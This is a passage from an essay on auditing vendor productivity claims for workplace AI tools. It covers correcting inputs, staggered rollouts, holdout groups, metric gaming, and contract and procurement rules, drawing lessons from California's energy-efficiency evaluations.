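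| Corrected so far | Predicted gain in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.1% |
| Share of time spent drafting | 7.8% |
| Share of time and saving per draft | 6.4% |
| Share of time, saving per draft and frequency of use | 5.0% |

Most of this shortfall comes from the vendor's assumption about how much drafting people do, so more training would recover little of it. The exact split depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting the frequency of use first would about double the points attributed to it. If the corrected inputs had given a projected gain of 8% but output had risen by only 5%, the auditor would need to look for a bottleneck after drafting.

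The firm can then use the 42% to discount the vendor's next claim, but it should first combine that figure with results from earlier audits. Suppose its earlier audits of similar tools found an average rate of 60%, and true rates vary from tool to tool with a standard deviation of 20 points. The larger audit has a standard error of about 10 points, so its weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%. The best estimate for the vendor's next tool is then 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 46%. The smaller audit has a standard error of about 31 points, so its weight is only 29% and the estimate is about 55%.

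A vendor who learns that a customer halves every claim can double its claims. The customer can protect itself by correcting the inputs instead of the total. It now knows what share of staff time goes to drafting, and the vendor can't change that number.

### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, teams get the tool in waves, and the firm compares those that have it with those still waiting. This is a randomized trial if the order is random. If managers choose the order, it is an event study, which assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. That assumption may not hold, because managers may well give the tool first to teams that were already improving.

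The design also fails if the waiting teams change their behavior, for example by postponing work until the tool arrives or using their own chatbots. It stops producing evidence once the last team has the tool, so it can measure long-term effects only if some teams wait a long time.

When the gain grows with practice, comparing teams that got the tool at different times can hide it. Suppose team A gets the tool in January and gains 5% in the first half of the year and 10% in the second. Team B gets it in July and gains 5%. Between the two halves, each team's output rises by 5 points, so an analyst who uses team A as the comparison for team B will conclude that the tool did nothing for B. The firm should compare each wave only with teams that don't yet have the tool.

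### A continuing holdout group

A firm can also keep a small, randomly chosen group working without the tool, or with an older version, for a year or more. The firm can then see whether the gain grows as people learn and the software improves, which the other two designs show poorly.

A holdout group works only if its members do without the tool, stay in their jobs, and keep getting the same kind of work as everyone else. It fails if they use their own chatbots, or if managers notice that they are slower and give them easier cases. Even a perfect holdout group can miss a gain if the group is too small. If a firm with 2,000 employees holds out 100, and output varies as much as in the example above, it can reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

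Rotating people through the holdout group a month at a time spreads the burden of working without the tool more fairly. But someone who has used the tool for a year may be less practiced at working without it, or may have learned better methods from it. In either case, her work during a month without it doesn't show how she would have worked if she had never had it.

### What if workers refuse to give up AI?

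METR's second trial lost developers who wouldn't work without their AI tools, and an employer that withdrew tools for an audit could meet the same resistance. An encouragement audit avoids this because nobody loses access, and a staggered rollout only delays access to a tool people don't yet have. Where staff already depend on AI, the firm can randomize who gets the next version or an additional tool first. This won't measure AI's total value to the firm, but it can help the firm decide whether to pay for the next upgrade, a choice more firms face than whether to remove AI altogether.

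### Do tools change faster than audits finish?

Energy evaluators had a similar problem. The assumptions behind California's 2006 to 2008 energy efficiency goals came from analyses done between 2002 and 2004, but the evaluators finalized their reports in 2010, after the market for light bulbs had changed. The California Public Utilities Commission concluded that the old estimates hadn't necessarily been wrong when it adopted them.

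An audit of AI software can easily be out of date in six months, so the auditor should record the software version as well as the date. A holdout group or staggered access to new features lets a firm repeat the measurement with each release at little extra cost. Old results remain partly useful because some of what they measure, such as the share of time people spend drafting and how often cases wait for a supervisor's signature, will probably change more slowly than the software.

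### Will people game the measure?

People who know that their firm counts closed cases may close them too early. The bonus trial in Illinois is encouraging because contractors didn't neglect work that earned no bonus, but they could not easily fake the fan test, and inspectors went on checking everything else. A firm should likewise choose an output that someone outside the team confirms, such as a case that the customer doesn't reopen, and keep its ordinary quality checks.

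Recording several measures also helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of them for AI laboratories that are automating their own research, and argues that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions might be harmless alone, as might more defects in AI-generated work, but the two together would be a reason for concern. An employer could similarly track output alongside error rates and hours worked. It should also avoid using the audit to judge individuals, because that would give them more reason to make their numbers look good.

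### Is an audit worth the cost?

California's 4% is a reasonable starting point for a budget. If 5,000 licenses cost $360 a year each, the firm spends $1.8 million a year, and 4% of that is $72,000. If there is a one-in-five chance that an audit would lead the firm to cancel a tool that does nothing for it, the expected saving is $360,000 in the first year. The audit is worth much less if the firm would renew the subscription whatever the result, which is a good reason to write down in the first step the conditions for canceling.

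A small firm can't follow this advice on its own. If 25 of its 50 employees had the tool and 25 didn't, the margin of error on the estimated gain would be about 11 percentage points either way, so the firm couldn't tell a 12% gain from a 1% gain. A trade association or public agency would need to run one audit across many small firms.

An audit can also miss benefits. The California State Auditor criticized the CPUC for counting what customers spend on new equipment but not the comfort or health they gain from it. A hypothetical water-heater program with $15,000 of costs and $14,000 of energy benefits fails the CPUC's test with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.93. Vermont adds 15% to energy benefits to allow for non-energy benefits, which would raise the ratio to 1.07. The 15% is a rough guess, and adding a similar allowance to an AI audit would make it easy to reach any desired answer. It is better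 to measure strain, quality and customer satisfaction separately, as some of the medical trials did.

### Who should commission the audit?

Neither the vendor nor the manager who chose the tool should audit the claim. The utilities' own figures for 2006 to 2008 were more than twice what independent evaluators found. Inside a firm, the finance or internal audit department is a better choice. It will need the vendor's usage logs, but the vendor shouldn't choose whom the audit includes.

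The CPUC's evaluators were independent, but they still received about 1,700 comments on their reports, and the utilities kept disputing the results. An interested party can also get the calculation right. The utility's contractor and the independent evaluators agreed almost exactly about the three programs for homes. A firm could therefore let a vendor do much of the measuring, provided that both sides fix the method in advance and someone independent checks a sample.

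Some results are too sensitive to publish, particularly at AI laboratories. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share those results only with outside auditors or government officials. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish totals for the whole industry.

### Contracts

A contract can include the written claim, give the buyer the right to randomize the rollout and publish the results, and require the vendor to hand over usage data. It can also tie part of the price to the measured gain, though this can go wrong, as it did in California.

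From 2007 the CPUC paid utilities a bonus that depended on evaluated savings. A utility earned 9% of the net benefits if it reached an average of 85% of its targets, nothing if it fell somewhat short, and a penalty if it fell below 65% of any target (Chandrashekeran, Zuckerman and Deason, 2014, *Raising the Stakes for Energy Efficiency*). For Pacific Gas and Electric, the evaluators' figures turned a $180 million reward into a $75 million penalty. In December 2010 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to stop adjusting the bonus for evaluated savings and base it on the original assumptions, at a lower rate.

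The majority reasoned that utilities couldn't have foreseen changes in thousands of assumptions. But the CPUC had earlier accepted that, without such an adjustment, utility managers would have an incentive to exaggerate their projected savings.

Chandrashekeran and colleagues recommend avoiding sharp cutoffs in payments, because a small change in an uncertain estimate can then change the payment a lot. The 700-person audit described above has this problem, since its interval runs from a loss to slightly more than the vendor promised. A payment that rises smoothly with the measured gain would cause fewer disputes. The CPUC adopted a bonus like this in 2013, with no penalties or sharp cutoffs. The researchers also advise setting the incentive before the program starts. The CPUC did not, so utilities could adjust their programs only at the margins.

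A full money-back guarantee also gives a firm less reason to train its staff, because it gets its money back if productivity doesn't rise. Similarly, Giraudet and colleagues point out that households with insured energy savings have less reason to limit their energy use, so the insurance should cover only part of the loss. A vendor could reasonably guarantee what it controls, such as the time saved on a task when people use the tool, and leave the buyer responsible for how often they use it.

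### Advertising and public procurement

Advertising rules can require a claim to match its evidence. In the Copilot case, the National Advertising Division objected that Microsoft had presented a survey of perceptions as a measurement of productivity. A useful general rule would require any percentage to come with the outcome measured, the number of people studied, the comparison group and, where it applies, the label "self-reported". Such rules can't make a company measure anything, because it can always avoid them by making a vaguer claim.

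Public buyers can ask for more, because they buy on a large scale and can publish what they learn. A government could require every large AI contract to set aside a share of its value for evaluation. For example, 4% of the NHS's £120 million Copilot deal would be £4.8 million. The government could also randomize the order in which hospitals get a tool and publish the results of every pilot, including those it abandoned. To avoid California's mistake, it should name an official to respond to each evaluation by a fixed date and record what changed as a result.
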